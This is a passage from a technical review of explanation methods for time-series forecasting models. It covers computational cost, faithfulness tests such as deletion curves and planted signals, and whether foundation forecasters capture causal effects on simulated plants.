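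In their study of load forecasts, Hertel and colleagues needed 128 combinations of inputs for each exact Shapley explanation. Each explanation took 5.12 seconds with Chronos-2 and 366.84 seconds with TabPFN-TS. This is much faster than running 128 ordinary forecasts, which would take 8.4 and 707 seconds, because withholding inputs leaves the model with a shorter history and fewer covariates to process. A year of daily explanations would take about half an hour with Chronos-2 and 37 hours with TabPFN-TS.

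Local shifts do not save computing time this way because the perturbed window is as long as the original. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 hours of past load. Shifting each hour at six scales would take 49,153 passes, or about 54 minutes to explain one forecast at the measured 65.6 milliseconds per pass.

A comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows that the number of passes can be a poor guide to the total time. They explained a small LSTM with eight channels and 24 input steps, using PAX-TS, TempShap and three other methods. WindowSHAP scores stretches of time, ShapG uses a graph of related inputs to reduce the number of sets, and *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) divides the channels into groups and scores each group over separate stretches of time.

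| Method | What gets a score | Forward passes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Group of channels over a stretch of time | 800 | 64.2 |
| ShapG | Whole channel | 5,900 | 1.3 |
| WindowSHAP | Stretch of time | 25,000 | 0.2 |
| PAX-TS | Cell | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| TempShap, 3 pairs of orders | Cell | 111,000 | 0.5 |
| ShapG | Cell | 706,000 | 23.6 |

GroupSegment-SHAP used the fewest passes but took the longest, because most of its running time went to grouping the channels and choosing where to cut the series. It was slowest only because the forecaster was tiny. It needs about 110,000 fewer passes than PAX-TS, so it becomes the faster of the two once a pass takes more than about 0.6 milliseconds. At the speed of TabPFN-TS, 5.5 seconds per forecast, GroupSegment-SHAP's 800 passes would take 74 minutes and PAX-TS's 111,000 would take a week.

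### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is to use fewer scales. With one upward and one downward shift instead of six scales, a seven-channel PAX-TS window needs 281 passes instead of 841. However, the analyst can no longer see whether the effect levels off as the change gets larger, which happens when a forecast reaches a cap.

Kreuzer and colleagues also suggest shifting only every second time step, which would reduce the total to 141. Every value still moves, because a local shift includes two neighbours on each side, but the timing becomes less precise. Suppose the forecast for 18:00 tomorrow depends only on the load at 18:00 today, and the analyst centres shifts only on odd hours. In a flat window, the map would show scores of 0.49 at 17:00 and 19:00 instead of a peak of 0.63 at 18:00.

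With hundreds of channels, the analyst may have to leave some out. When Choi, Park and Cho tested which channels help a simple linear model, they evaluated at most 32 target channels per dataset and considered at most 128 others for each target, chosen by correlation. Limiting the targets would not reduce the number of passes for PAX-TS, since each pass returns every forecast. Shifting only 128 channels would reduce the number of passes for Electricity from 184,897 to 73,729.

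Such a limit can change the conclusion. One of their tests compared giving the linear model a separate set of channels for each horizon with giving it one shared set. On PeMS04, another traffic dataset, separate sets raised the squared error at 48 steps by 8.8% with a limit of 64 channels, but lowered it by 29.0% with a limit of 128 and by 13.4% with a limit of 192. Correlation may also be a bad way to choose channels for an explanation. The median rank correlation between the channels' correlation scores and iTransformer's reliance on them was only 0.02, so the analyst could discard channels that the forecaster uses heavily.

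Grouping inputs saves more passes, and moving related channels together can make the perturbed window more plausible. But it hides differences within each group. Hertel and colleagues treated the whole last day of load as one input, so their scores cannot show whether the evening peak mattered more than the night. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the relevant parts of two channels were centred on steps 9 and 17. GroupSegment-SHAP put them at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order, because its groups did not separate those channels from the others. PAX-TS put them at 9.4 and 15.2.

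A compromise is to shift whole channels first and then examine single time steps only in the channels that change the forecast. Shifting each whole Electricity channel at six scales takes 1,927 passes. This first stage would miss a channel if the forecaster responds only to the difference between two of its recent values, because shifting the whole channel leaves that difference unchanged. Kreuzer and colleagues also recommend examining channels before time steps, but their channel matrix already requires shifting every cell, so this order makes the results easier to read without saving any passes.

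To get a general picture of the forecaster, the analyst can explain a sample of windows. Zhao and colleagues found that the four most important channels stabilised within a few dozen windows, but their scores took longer. However, a small sample may contain no public holidays and so understate the importance of a holiday marker.

Running many perturbed windows in one batch saves time without losing any detail, because the windows do not depend on each other and a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. Memory limits the batch size. The 184,896 perturbed versions of one Electricity window would take up about 23 gigabytes before the forecaster did any calculations, so the analyst has to split them into smaller batches. Batching saves less time with a large forecaster that already uses most of the processor's capacity on a single window.

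If the forecaster is differentiable and the analyst can access its internals, gradients can replace many of the perturbations. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of a single output to every input. For the peak of an Electricity forecast, that pass could replace the 184,896 shifted windows. But a full map needs a backward pass for each output, and gradients describe only very small changes, so they would not reveal a cap that the forecast has not reached.

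Gradient methods can also be slower than perturbation. Li and colleagues timed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients at many points between a reference input and the window. It took longer than TimeSHAP on all four of their datasets, including ETTh1 (52 seconds versus 20) and the weather data (259 versus 133). Their own latent-state method took 2 and 15 seconds on the same two datasets, but it needs access to the forecaster's internal representations and does not score the channels separately.

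Some inputs have no gradient. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, explained a wind power forecaster with a method that averages gradients between each window and a set of 5,000 background samples. The software assigned no importance to one input, a whole number identifying the wind site. After they changed the code to use the gradients of the vector that the network assigns to each site, the site number ranked as the most important input overall. An analyst could have detected its effect without access to the network's internals by entering a different site's number and rerunning the forecaster.

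## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the forecaster

An explanation is *faithful* if its scores reflect how the forecaster uses its input. An analyst cannot judge this by looking at the scores, because high scores on yesterday's evening peak look sensible to anyone who knows electricity demand, whether or not the forecaster uses the peak. Kreuzer and colleagues compared the explanations from PAX-TS, TS-MULE and ShapTime only by eye, on one window of financial data. Stricter tests compare the scores with a known answer, or delete the highest-ranked inputs and measure the effect on the forecast.

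### Planted signals

In a planted-signal test, the researcher generates the data and so knows which inputs determine the target. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test, which also supplied their running times, on an LSTM with an input of eight channels and 24 time steps, numbered from 0. The target was the mean of one channel over steps 8 to 10 plus the mean of another over steps 16 to 18, with some noise, so the true centres were 9 and 17. The average positions of the scores were 9.4 and 15.2 for PAX-TS, and 9.4 and 16.4 for TempShap.

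All four errors are towards the window's midpoint of 11.5, as expected if every time step received a little of the score. For the second channel, spreading 11% of the score evenly would explain TempShap's 16.4, and spreading 33% would explain the 15.2 from PAX-TS. The smoothing in PAX-TS is probably not the main cause, because it spreads the score in both directions.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a smaller test with six time steps and two channels. This gives only 4,096 sets of cells, so they could calculate the exact Shapley values. The exact values and TempShap's sampled values both had an average position of 2.54, compared with the planted centre of 2.5.

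The planted rule describes the data and not necessarily the forecaster, which is a weakness of these tests. The eight channels formed two correlated blocks, so the LSTM could have learned to use a neighbouring channel in place of one in the rule. If it did, a faithful explanation would differ from the planted answer.

The values were also independent from one time step to the next, so no neighbouring step carried the same information and the right answer was unambiguous. But independent values have no smooth curve or daily cycle for a replacement to break, so a method could pass this test and still give misleading explanations of hourly load.

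The choice of planted pattern can also bias the test. *GroupSegment-SHAP* acknowledges that its patterns, groups of channels over stretches of time, may favour its own method. The narrow bands used to test TempShap similarly suit methods that score single cells.

### Linear forecasters

With a linear forecaster, an explanation can be checked against exact Shapley values on real data, because a cell's Shapley value for the forecast is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the replacement value. Zhao and colleagues ran this test with DLinear on the Jena weather, ETTh1 and exchange rate data.

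TempShap's scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the correct scores on all three datasets. For the version of ShapG that scores single cells, the correlations were between 0.87 and 0.99.

A perfect result shows that the software calculates what it should, but a linear forecaster makes the test easy. Restoring a cell changes the forecast by the same amount whatever the other cells contain, so replacing one cell at a time would also get every score right, even though that method fails when either of two inputs is enough on its own. Implausible windows also cause no trouble, because a linear forecaster responds to them exactly as it does to real ones.

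PAX-TS measures sensitivity, so the analyst would have to compare its scores with a different reference, the coefficients themselves. The local shift complicates this comparison because it mixes the coefficients of neighbouring steps.

### A deletion test, step by step

A deletion test needs no known answer, so it works with any forecaster and any data. Zhao and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Rank all the cells from the highest score to the lowest, using 24 test windows.
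2. In 24 other test windows, replace the top 10% of cells with their training means. For the Jena data, this is about 34 of the 336 cells.
3. Run the forecaster and record its average squared error.
4. Replace the next 10% and repeat until no original values remain.
5. Rescale the results so that performance U is 1 for the original windows and 0 for windows with every cell replaced. Plotting U against the share of deleted cells gives the *deletion curve*.
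6. Reduce the curve to one score, S, which gives more weight to early drops:

S = Σ 0.8^(j − 1) × (U at step j − 1, minus U at step j)

The drop at the first step counts in full, and each later drop counts 80% as much as the one before. With ten steps, a curve that falls to zero immediately scores 1, a steady decline scores 0.45, and a curve that stays at 1 until the last step scores 0.13. A higher score is supposed to mean a better ranking.

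The two-coefficient forecaster shows how the score can exceed 1. Suppose the window is 90 and 100, the training mean is 95 and the outcome is 88, and the analyst deletes one value at a time:

| Value deleted first | U at the start | U after one deletion | U after both | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | −1.86 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Earlier value | 1 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.77 |

Deleting the last value first leaves a window of 90 and 95, from which the forecaster predicts 84. This is worse than the 85.5 it predicts with no real data, so U is negative. Deleting the earlier value first makes the forecast slightly more accurate than the original, so U rises above 1.

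A deletion curve needs a comparison, because replacing enough cells in any order will damage a forecast. The comparison can delete cells in random order or start with the lowest-ranked cells, whose removal should hardly affect the forecast if the ranking is good. An *insertion test* instead starts with every cell replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first.

### Scoring the change in the forecast

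Zhao and colleagues measured how much worse the forecast became, which requires the actual outcome. It is also possible to measure only how far the forecast moves. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted two such scores from classification:

- *Area over the perturbation curve for regression* (AOPCR) is the average change in the forecast after deleting the top input, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.
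- *Ablation percentage threshold* (APT) is the percentage of inputs that must go before the forecast changes by 10%.

They filled deleted inputs with random values of the same variable and averaged the forecasts over many draws. In the two-coefficient example, deleting the last value lowers the forecast by 3 on average, and deleting both lowers it by 1.5. The AOPCR is therefore 2.25 for this order and 0 for the reverse order. The APT is 100% for both orders, because even deleting everything lowers the average forecast by less than 10%.

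Ozyegen and colleagues tested the scores on household electricity use and on sales at Rossmann, a chain of drug stores. They compared SHAP with replacing one input at a time by its mean. These are the results for an LSTM when they deleted the inputs that raised the forecast most:

| Dataset and score | SHAP | One at a time | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, AOPCR (higher is better) | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
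| Electricity, APT (lower is better) | 14.1% | 13.0% | 52.3% |
| Rossmann, AOPCR (higher is better) | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.000 |
| Rossmann, APT (lower is better) | 11.7% | 9.3% | 36.2% |

On both datasets, SHAP has the best AOPCR but not the best APT. In an electricity window of 168 hours and six variables, AOPCR covers the top ten inputs in the ranking, or 1% of the window, while APT depends on more than a tenth. AOPCR is the better score for an analyst who wants to name a few decisive readings, and APT is better for one who wants the whole ranking to be right.

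Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran deletion and insertion tests on a neural network that forecasts grocery sales. Over 30 randomly chosen series, the attribution ranking beat random order by an average of 0.22 in the deletion test and 0.27 in the insertion test. Both differences were statistically significant, including when the tests were repeated with five different random sets of background data. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the average can be positive even if the ranking fails on many individual series.

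However, the standard deviations between series were 0.24 and 0.44. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the ranking would do worse than random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. The ranking also appears to come from SHAP scores for single time steps, not from the grouped contributions that Kechyn proposes as the main explanation. Those contributions add up exactly to the forecast whatever order the groups are restored in, so the exact sum is no evidence that a particular order is right.

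### A result that reverses with the replacement value

Deletion tests also perturb the input, so they can have the same problem as the explanations they are meant to check. Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this in forecasting. They trained three forecasters on each of three datasets, three times each, for 27 runs.

When they replaced deleted cells with the training mean, TempShap's ranking beat PAX-TS in 24 of the 27 runs. They then kept the same rankings, windows and deletion steps, but filled the deleted cells with values that were likely given the remaining cells. TempShap now beat PAX-TS in only 3 of 27. The table also includes leave-one-out and an *unsigned* version of TempShap, which ranks cells by the size of their scores and ignores whether they reduce or increase the error:

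| Ranking | Mean: median S | Mean: wins against PAX-TS | Likely values: median S | Likely values: wins against PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 0.931 | 24 | 0.097 | 3 |
| TempShap, unsigned | 0.901 | 16 | 0.269 | 17 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | – | 0.212 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | 10 | 0.216 | 11 |

TempShap's wins against leave-one-out fell from 26 to 11. Two other Shapley methods had each beaten PAX-TS in 24 runs, but then won only three and four.

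A poor imputer could have caused the reversal. Zhao and colleagues took the likely values from a joint normal distribution fitted to the training windows, and checked for one training seed how closely these values matched the deleted ones. On ETTh1, the likely values were less accurate than the training mean for 22 of 72 sets of deleted cells. On the Jena and exchange rate data, they were at least as accurate as the mean for all 72 sets in each dataset.

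Leaving out all nine ETTh1 runs does not restore the original result, so the bad fit on ETTh1 does not explain the difference. In the remaining 18 runs, TempShap beat leave-one-out only 5 times. It beat PAX-TS in only 3 of all 27 runs, and so in at most 3 of these 18. But filling windows with values that are more accurate than the mean does not make the windows realistic, because likely values are smoother than real readings.

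The first result also had weaknesses. The test may have favored TempShap over PAX-TS because it used the same replacement value and squared error as TempShap, while PAX-TS ranks cells by sensitivity and never uses the actual outcome. These choices cannot explain TempShap's whole advantage, since leave-one-out shares both and still did worse. The reported significance also treats the 27 runs as independent, although they come from only nine combinations of dataset and forecaster. TempShap had the higher average in eight of those nine, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 rather than the reported value below 0.0001.

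Much of TempShap's advantage came from the signs of its attributions. With its ranking, the test first deletes the cells that reduce the error and leaves those that increase it, as in the two-value example. On the Jena data, the resulting forecasts were worse than those made with every cell at its mean, and S reached 1.95 for DLinear. A score that high partly measures how poorly the forecaster performs on a window of half real values and half means.

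TempShap calculates its scores in such windows, so they unsurprisingly predict what happens there. When likely values fill the gaps, the remaining cells can restore a deleted cell's information, and a cell that was harmful beside a row of averages may not be harmful anymore. This is a plausible reason for the reversal, but Zhao and colleagues leave the question open.

The reversal shows that a deletion score depends on both the ranking and the replacement value, so a ranking that wins with one replacement may lose with another. It does not show that PAX-TS is more faithful than TempShap, because the unsigned ranking uses the same Shapley values as TempShap and had the highest median score in the second test. That test is also hard to interpret. A ten-step curve that never rises must score at least 0.13, so TempShap's median of 0.097 means that deleting some cells made the forecasts more accurate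 in at least half of its runs.

This weakens other comparisons in forecasting. *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports significant gains on four datasets using only the mean, and the pass rates in *NVExplain* also use the mean.

### The same problem in classification

Studies of time series classifiers have found similar reversals. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared seven explanation methods using 16 kinds of replacement. They replaced the values each method ranked highest and counted how many of the 3,601 training recordings in the FordA sensor dataset changed class. Occlusion came first when the replacements were zeros, with 2,029 changes, but last when they were unusually low values over short stretches, with 1,639. A simple gradient method came first in that second test, with 2,088.

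When the replacement was zero, the other six methods each changed the predicted class of between 1,743 and 1,746 recordings. Such similar totals from different rankings suggest that the count depends more on the classifier than on the explanations. For example, if a classifier assigns any heavily altered recording to one class, the prediction will change for every recording from the other class and no others.

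Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated this effect in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. Their score subtracts the curve for deleting the most relevant values first from the curve for deleting the least relevant first, so higher is better. Scores varied between classes, often most for the replacements with the best average scores. The best replacement also depended on the classifier. On two datasets, random noise worked relatively well for one network, while zeros or local averages worked better for another.

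Something similar could happen in forecasting, with different kinds of day in place of classes. Replacing the load and temperature with their means barely changes the forecast on a mild weekday, when both may already be close to those means, however good the ranking is. The same replacement changes the forecast a great deal on a freezing holiday. An analyst could calculate separate deletion scores for ordinary days, holidays and extreme weather to see whether one group dominates the average.

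A test is also easy to repeat with several replacements, because the ranking stays the same. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this for a classifier, with three replacement rules. The result is more convincing if one explanation scores best under all of them.

Another option is to retrain the model on data with the deletions already made, so that the gaps in the test inputs also appear in its training data. Schlegel and colleagues planned to add a test of this kind, called ROAR, to their benchmark. Retraining takes much longer, and it produces a different model from the one the analyst set out to explain.

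### Whether the explanation stays the same

An explanation that changes between runs is hard to trust. Kreuzer and colleagues point out that PAX-TS and ShapTime always give the same result for a given forecaster and window. TS-MULE depends on random masks, so its explanations can change from one run to the next.

TempShap samples random orders, so Zhao and colleagues ran it with eight random seeds and compared the resulting time profiles with one from a much larger sample. A time profile shows how a channel's score is divided among the time steps. With 32 pairs of orders, less than 2.1% of the score was at the wrong time steps in eight of nine cases. The figure was 16.4% for the transformer on exchange rates. An analyst can run this check without knowing the right answer, and can add more pairs if the profiles differ.

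An explanation can be repeatable and still be wrong, since a method that always gives every input the same score would be perfectly repeatable. Repeatability also doesn't show how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022) tested this in *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, using a classifier that recognises emotional states from body sensors. They added small random changes to half of each window and measured how far the explanation moved. The results varied with the explanation methods' settings and the window length. LIME and Integrated Gradients seemed more stable than SmoothGrad, but this may only be because their scores are smaller.

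One could compare the explanations of two forecasts for the same evening, one made at 08:00 and the other at 09:00. A large difference would need investigating, but would not prove that the explanation method is at fault. If the forecast is close to a cap, a small change in the input can reduce the forecaster's sensitivity from 0.6 to zero, and a faithful explanation has to change with it.

### Whether explanations help people

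Even a faithful and stable explanation may not help the person reading it. Kreuzer and colleagues call the explanations from PAX-TS "human-comprehensible" but did not test them on users. No published study appears to have tested whether people who rely on forecasts make better decisions with perturbation-based explanations. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) described the evaluation of explanations for forecasts as unexplored, and the few later studies with people have addressed other questions.

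In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations helped people predict a forecaster's output. Participants saw 20 series and drew the forecast they expected, first without an explanation and then with one. A language model had written the explanations, and an automated test had already sorted them into useful and not useful. The explanations sorted as useful made the drawings 5% more accurate, and the others made them 11% less accurate.

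So a bad explanation can be worse than none. But the language model saw the forecast before explaining it, and its texts often described the forecast's shape, such as a slight rise that then levels off. A reader can draw a flat line from that description without learning anything about how the forecaster works.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) studied how people adjust product forecasts when the software shows them more of the underlying model. With the more transparent designs, fewer participants said they enjoyed the task and more reported difficulty or confusion. Many saw the value of the tool but wanted more time or explanation to get used to it.

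Researchers could test perturbation-based explanations directly by giving grid operators the same load forecasts with and without the scores and comparing the cost of the power they schedule. The test should include days when the forecast is badly wrong. According to a review that Aksu and colleagues cite, explanations are useful only if they help people verify a model's predictions, and an operator who trusts every forecast more because it comes with scores could make worse decisions.

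## Whether the forecaster responds as the real system would

A faithful explanation can show that the forecast would rise if an input were higher, but users often want to know whether the outcome itself would rise.

Kreuzer and colleagues suggest using PAX-TS scores to answer the question "How can we increase the trend of the forecast?" An analyst can do this just by editing the past values and rerunning the forecaster, but a factory manager who asks the question presumably wants productivity itself to rise. They also suggest using PAX-TS with soil moisture forecasts to tune an irrigation system so that the minimum moisture level increases. However, the scores measure how the forecaster responds to edited inputs, which may differ from how the soil responds to irrigation.

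Suppose each hour of watering adds 2 points of soil moisture, and each degree above the normal temperature removes 3. The farm waters for one hour per degree above normal, so its records show moisture falling by 1 point for every hour of watering. A forecaster that does not receive the temperature learns this relationship, and forecasts well as long as the farm keeps its routine. If the analyst adds an hour of watering to the input, the forecast falls by 1 point, even though an extra hour of watering on the farm would raise soil moisture by 2.

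*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts from visitors' symptoms whether they have Covid. Taking cough drops may change the prediction, but the visitor is still infected.

In causal notation, P(outcome | history, input) describes what usually follows when the input takes a certain value, and P(outcome | history, do(input)) describes what follows when someone sets it to that value. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) points out that current foundation models that accept covariates estimate the first. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect of changing a model's input "inherently association" and studies the extra conditions that would make it causal. Researchers often don't check such conditions. *From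 Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data.

### Simulated plants with exact answers

A historical record contains only what happened, not what a different input would have caused. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, avoided this problem by simulating *plants*, the engineering term for machines or processes with an input and an output. The test has four steps:

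1. Simulate a plant for 1,024 time steps with a random input, and give the forecaster the resulting inputs and outputs.
2. Continue the simulation for 128 steps with one future input, then repeat it from the same state with another. The difference between the two outputs is the *true effect*.
3. Give the forecaster each future input in turn, as a covariate known in advance. The difference between its forecasts is the *predicted effect*.
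4. Compare the two effects, treating each as a list of 128 numbers whose size is its straight-line length:

error = size of (predicted effect − true effect) / size of true effect

sensitivity = size of predicted effect / size of true effect

This perturbation changes a future covariate rather than the past, and any bias common to both forecasts cancels out. A perfect forecaster has an error of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, while one that ignores the change has an error of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both measures are necessary. If the true effect is a single jump of 3 and the forecaster predicts the same jump one step early, its sensitivity is 1 but its error is 1.41.

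Won used six alternative inputs: the original halved, doubled, removed or with a step added, a sine wave, and a new random series. The table gives median errors over 30 random versions of each plant. The classical methods fit a model to the same 1,024 steps, and the last column shows the best of the six methods for each plant. Won chose the best method using the test results, which favours the classical methods in the comparison.

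| Simulated plant | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with added noise | Chronos-2 after fine-tuning | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response with a delay | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Simple oscillator | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Oscillator with two frequencies | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Oscillator with a stiffening spring | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Wiener–Hammerstein (saturation between two linear parts) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
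| Oscillator with dry friction | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Hysteresis | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS are missing from the table because their errors were between 0.99 and 1.02 on all six plants where Won tested them. Their sensitivity was always below 0.15. The cause is how they handle covariates by default. TimesFM-2.5 fits a linear regression of the output on the input at the same time step, then forecasts the residual. But an oscillator keeps moving long after a push, so the input at one step explains almost none of the output at that step.

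Won gave TimesFM-2.5 the input's previous 32 values as extra covariates. The model's sensitivity rose to between 0.81 and 1.08, which shows that the default interface had caused the weak response. The errors on the simulated plants were still between 0.40 and 0.87, so the predicted effects were about the right size but had the wrong shape.

With the default interface, the plant's input would score near zero even though it drives the plant's output, as with the channel that TiRex-2 barely used.

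Chronos-2 responded in the right direction, but its predicted effects were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. On the simple oscillator, its error was 0.67, compared with 0.01 for ARX, a linear model of past inputs and outputs that suits this oscillator exactly. Even with 8,192 past steps, Chronos-2 had an error of 0.57, while ARX reached 0.02 with only 256. Scaling up Chronos-2's predicted effects by the ideal multiplier would still leave an error of 0.56.

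Chronos-2's error fell on every plant when Won added random noise to the past outputs and averaged four forecasts. On the simple oscillator, it fell to 0.36. The experiments do not establish why, but they suggest that the clean simulated histories were unlike the model's training data.

### Fine-tuning and measured plants

Results from fine-tuning support this explanation. Won trained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series from the first five kinds of plant in the table. The model's sensitivity rose to between 0.83 and 0.96, and its error fell on every plant, including the two kinds it had not seen in training. A specialised transformer trained on the same series had almost as low an error on the Wiener–Hammerstein system (0.22 compared with 0.20), so most of the gain came from the data. However, fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse at ordinary forecasting. Its median scaled error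 on 200 hourly series from the M4 competition rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

Won also tested the models on records from four physical systems. Nobody knows what these systems would have done with other inputs, so the table shows ordinary forecasting errors, where 1 is as bad as predicting the mean:

| Measured plant | Chronos-2 | After fine-tuning | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark | 0.556 | 0.182 | 0.125 |
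| Cascaded Tanks | 1.197 | 0.428 | 0.495 |
| Silverbox | 0.544 | 0.629 | 0.039 |
| Shaken beam with friction | 0.303 | 0.195 | 0.045 |

The classical methods were clearly better on three of the four, and the result for the tanks was a statistical tie. Fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse on Silverbox, which completes a cycle in about nine time steps, while the simulated oscillators used for fine-tuning took at least ten. Resampling the record to three times as many steps per cycle lowered the fine-tuned model's error to 0.268, so the mismatch in speed explains part of the failure. A model fine-tuned on simulated plants may therefore be inaccurate for a real plant that runs faster or slower than they do.

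For real records, Won suggests replacing the future input with the input from another window and measuring how much the error rises. On the three public benchmarks, the error of TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS changed by at most 0.01, which confirms that they do not use the input. A large rise shows that a forecaster uses the input, but not that it predicts the input's effect correctly.

Forecasters can also respond weakly to a known cause, such as the flow of a river upstream. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, used two gauges on the Delaware River, 100 miles and roughly 14 hours apart. Adding the upstream gauge reduced the downstream forecasting error by 24% for DLinear but by only 6% for Chronos-2. Perturbing the upstream readings would therefore probably change Chronos-2's downstream forecast very little, even though the upstream water does reach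 the downstream gauge.

### The right size for the wrong reason

The inputs to Won's simulated plants were random, so nothing else could have driven both the input and the output. But on the farm in the earlier example, hot weather affects both the watering and the soil. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, compared the two situations by asking forecasters the same what-if question after simulated histories in which a hidden variable drove both the control and the outcome, and after histories in which the control varied at random.

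When the control had no effect, the correct answer was zero after either history. After the random history, all four models gave 0.00. After the other history, they predicted that raising the control by 1 would raise the outcome by 0.44 (TabPFN-TS), 0.47 (Chronos-2), 0.48 (TiRex-2) and 0.72 (TimesFM-2.5 with its covariate regression). A plain least-squares regression made the same kind of mistake, predicting a rise of 0.42. TimesFM-2.5 responded strongly here, unlike in Won's tests, because the simulated control was linked to the outcome in the same time step, which a same-time regression can detect.

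A regression can correct the mistake if it also receives the third variable, including its future values. Giving the foundation models the same information removed about two-thirds of the false effect for Chronos-2, one-third for TiRex-2 and almost none for TabPFN-TS. So an analyst cannot assume that adding temperature to the inputs will make a forecaster's response to watering match the true effect.

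Bai also used a wind tunnel and a light tunnel whose controls had been set at random, so the controls' real effects could be measured. The models without extra training showed only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect in the wind tunnel and 0.6 to 0.8 times in the light tunnel. The same forecaster can therefore exaggerate one effect and understate another, so no single correction factor would fix both.

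Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on histories with random controls shrank the gap between its predictions after the two kinds of history by 52% to 61%, while raising its forecasting error by only 1% to 3%. Bai limited this increase by mixing in synthetic series like those from the model's original training. When Won mixed in real series from the M4 competition instead, ordinary forecasting became even worse. But Bai's fine-tuned model still predicted an effect of 0.41 where the true effect was zero, about the same as least squares.

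What-if questions also tend to involve values that the history does not contain, such as a price the shop has never charged. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, built tests from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and added covariate effects of known size. They measured skill as the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last value. Skill fell sharply when the future covariates went beyond their past range:

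| Model | Skill on repeated values | Skill on new values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, a language model | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| TS-ICL, a time series foundation model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 65.0% | 6.7% |

TimesFM-3, a newer multivariate forecaster (Jain and Sen, 2026), beat XGBoost by 10 points on repeated values and 35 on new ones, but its own skill also fell on the new values. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in data on tumour growth, river flow and intensive care, where new values in the planned inputs raised the error in 52 of 54 comparisons across six models. Keeping a perturbation within the range of the history avoids this source of error, but not error caused by a hidden variable.

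### Changing the process that generates the series

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue that editing the values of a finished series has no clear meaning. They instead change a parameter of the process that generates the series. They write a small simulator, draw its random noise once, and run it several times with that same noise but different parameter values. Every input is plausible because it is a series that the simulator could have produced.

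For example, each value in a process might be β times the previous value plus noise. Starting from 0 with noise of 1, 0 and −1, a β of 0.5 gives the series 1, 0.5 and −0.75. If the analyst raises only β, to 0.9, the process becomes more persistent and the series becomes 1, 0.9 and −0.19.

This can have the same effect as an ordinary perturbation. In a random walk with drift, each value is the previous one plus a constant and some noise. Raising the constant by z adds z after one step, 2z after two steps and so on, which is the PAX-TS trend change with the first value held fixed. That perturbation is therefore fully realistic, at least for this process. No PAX-TS perturbation reproduces the change in β, because the effect of changing β on each value depends on all the earlier noise.

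The study gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 inputs of 200 steps and had them forecast the next 200. For each of six patterns, it varied one parameter across six settings, with 50 draws of noise. It then estimated that parameter from both the input and the forecast to check whether the forecast had kept the pattern.

| Pattern | What changed | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Drift per step, −0.05 to 0.05 | Kept the drift | Underestimated it |
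| Autoregressive process | β, −0.5 to 0.98 | Nearly flat, usually too persistent | Nearly flat, usually too persistent |
| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Kept it | Kept it |
| Regime switch (a line that alternately rises and falls) | Steps between reversals, 5 to 100 | Failed from 50 | Failed from 25 |
| Energy release (a build-up that resets at a threshold) | Threshold, 5 to 100 | Mostly kept the pattern | Smoothed it from 25, lost it from 50 |
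| Fractional Brownian motion | Tendency of movements to continue | Too persistent | Even more persistent |

Jander and colleagues conclude that both models tend to overestimate persistence, and suggest that the models' training data contained too many trends and cycles. The evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks, because the best single forecast leaves out unpredictable future noise and is therefore smoother than the series. With a β of 0.6, less than 1% of the last value remains after ten steps, so the correct forecast for the other 190 steps is a nearly flat line. The estimate of β then depends largely on tiny fluctuations in that line. Even a perfect forecaster would look too persistent on fractional Brownian motion, since its forecasts would be smoother than the input.

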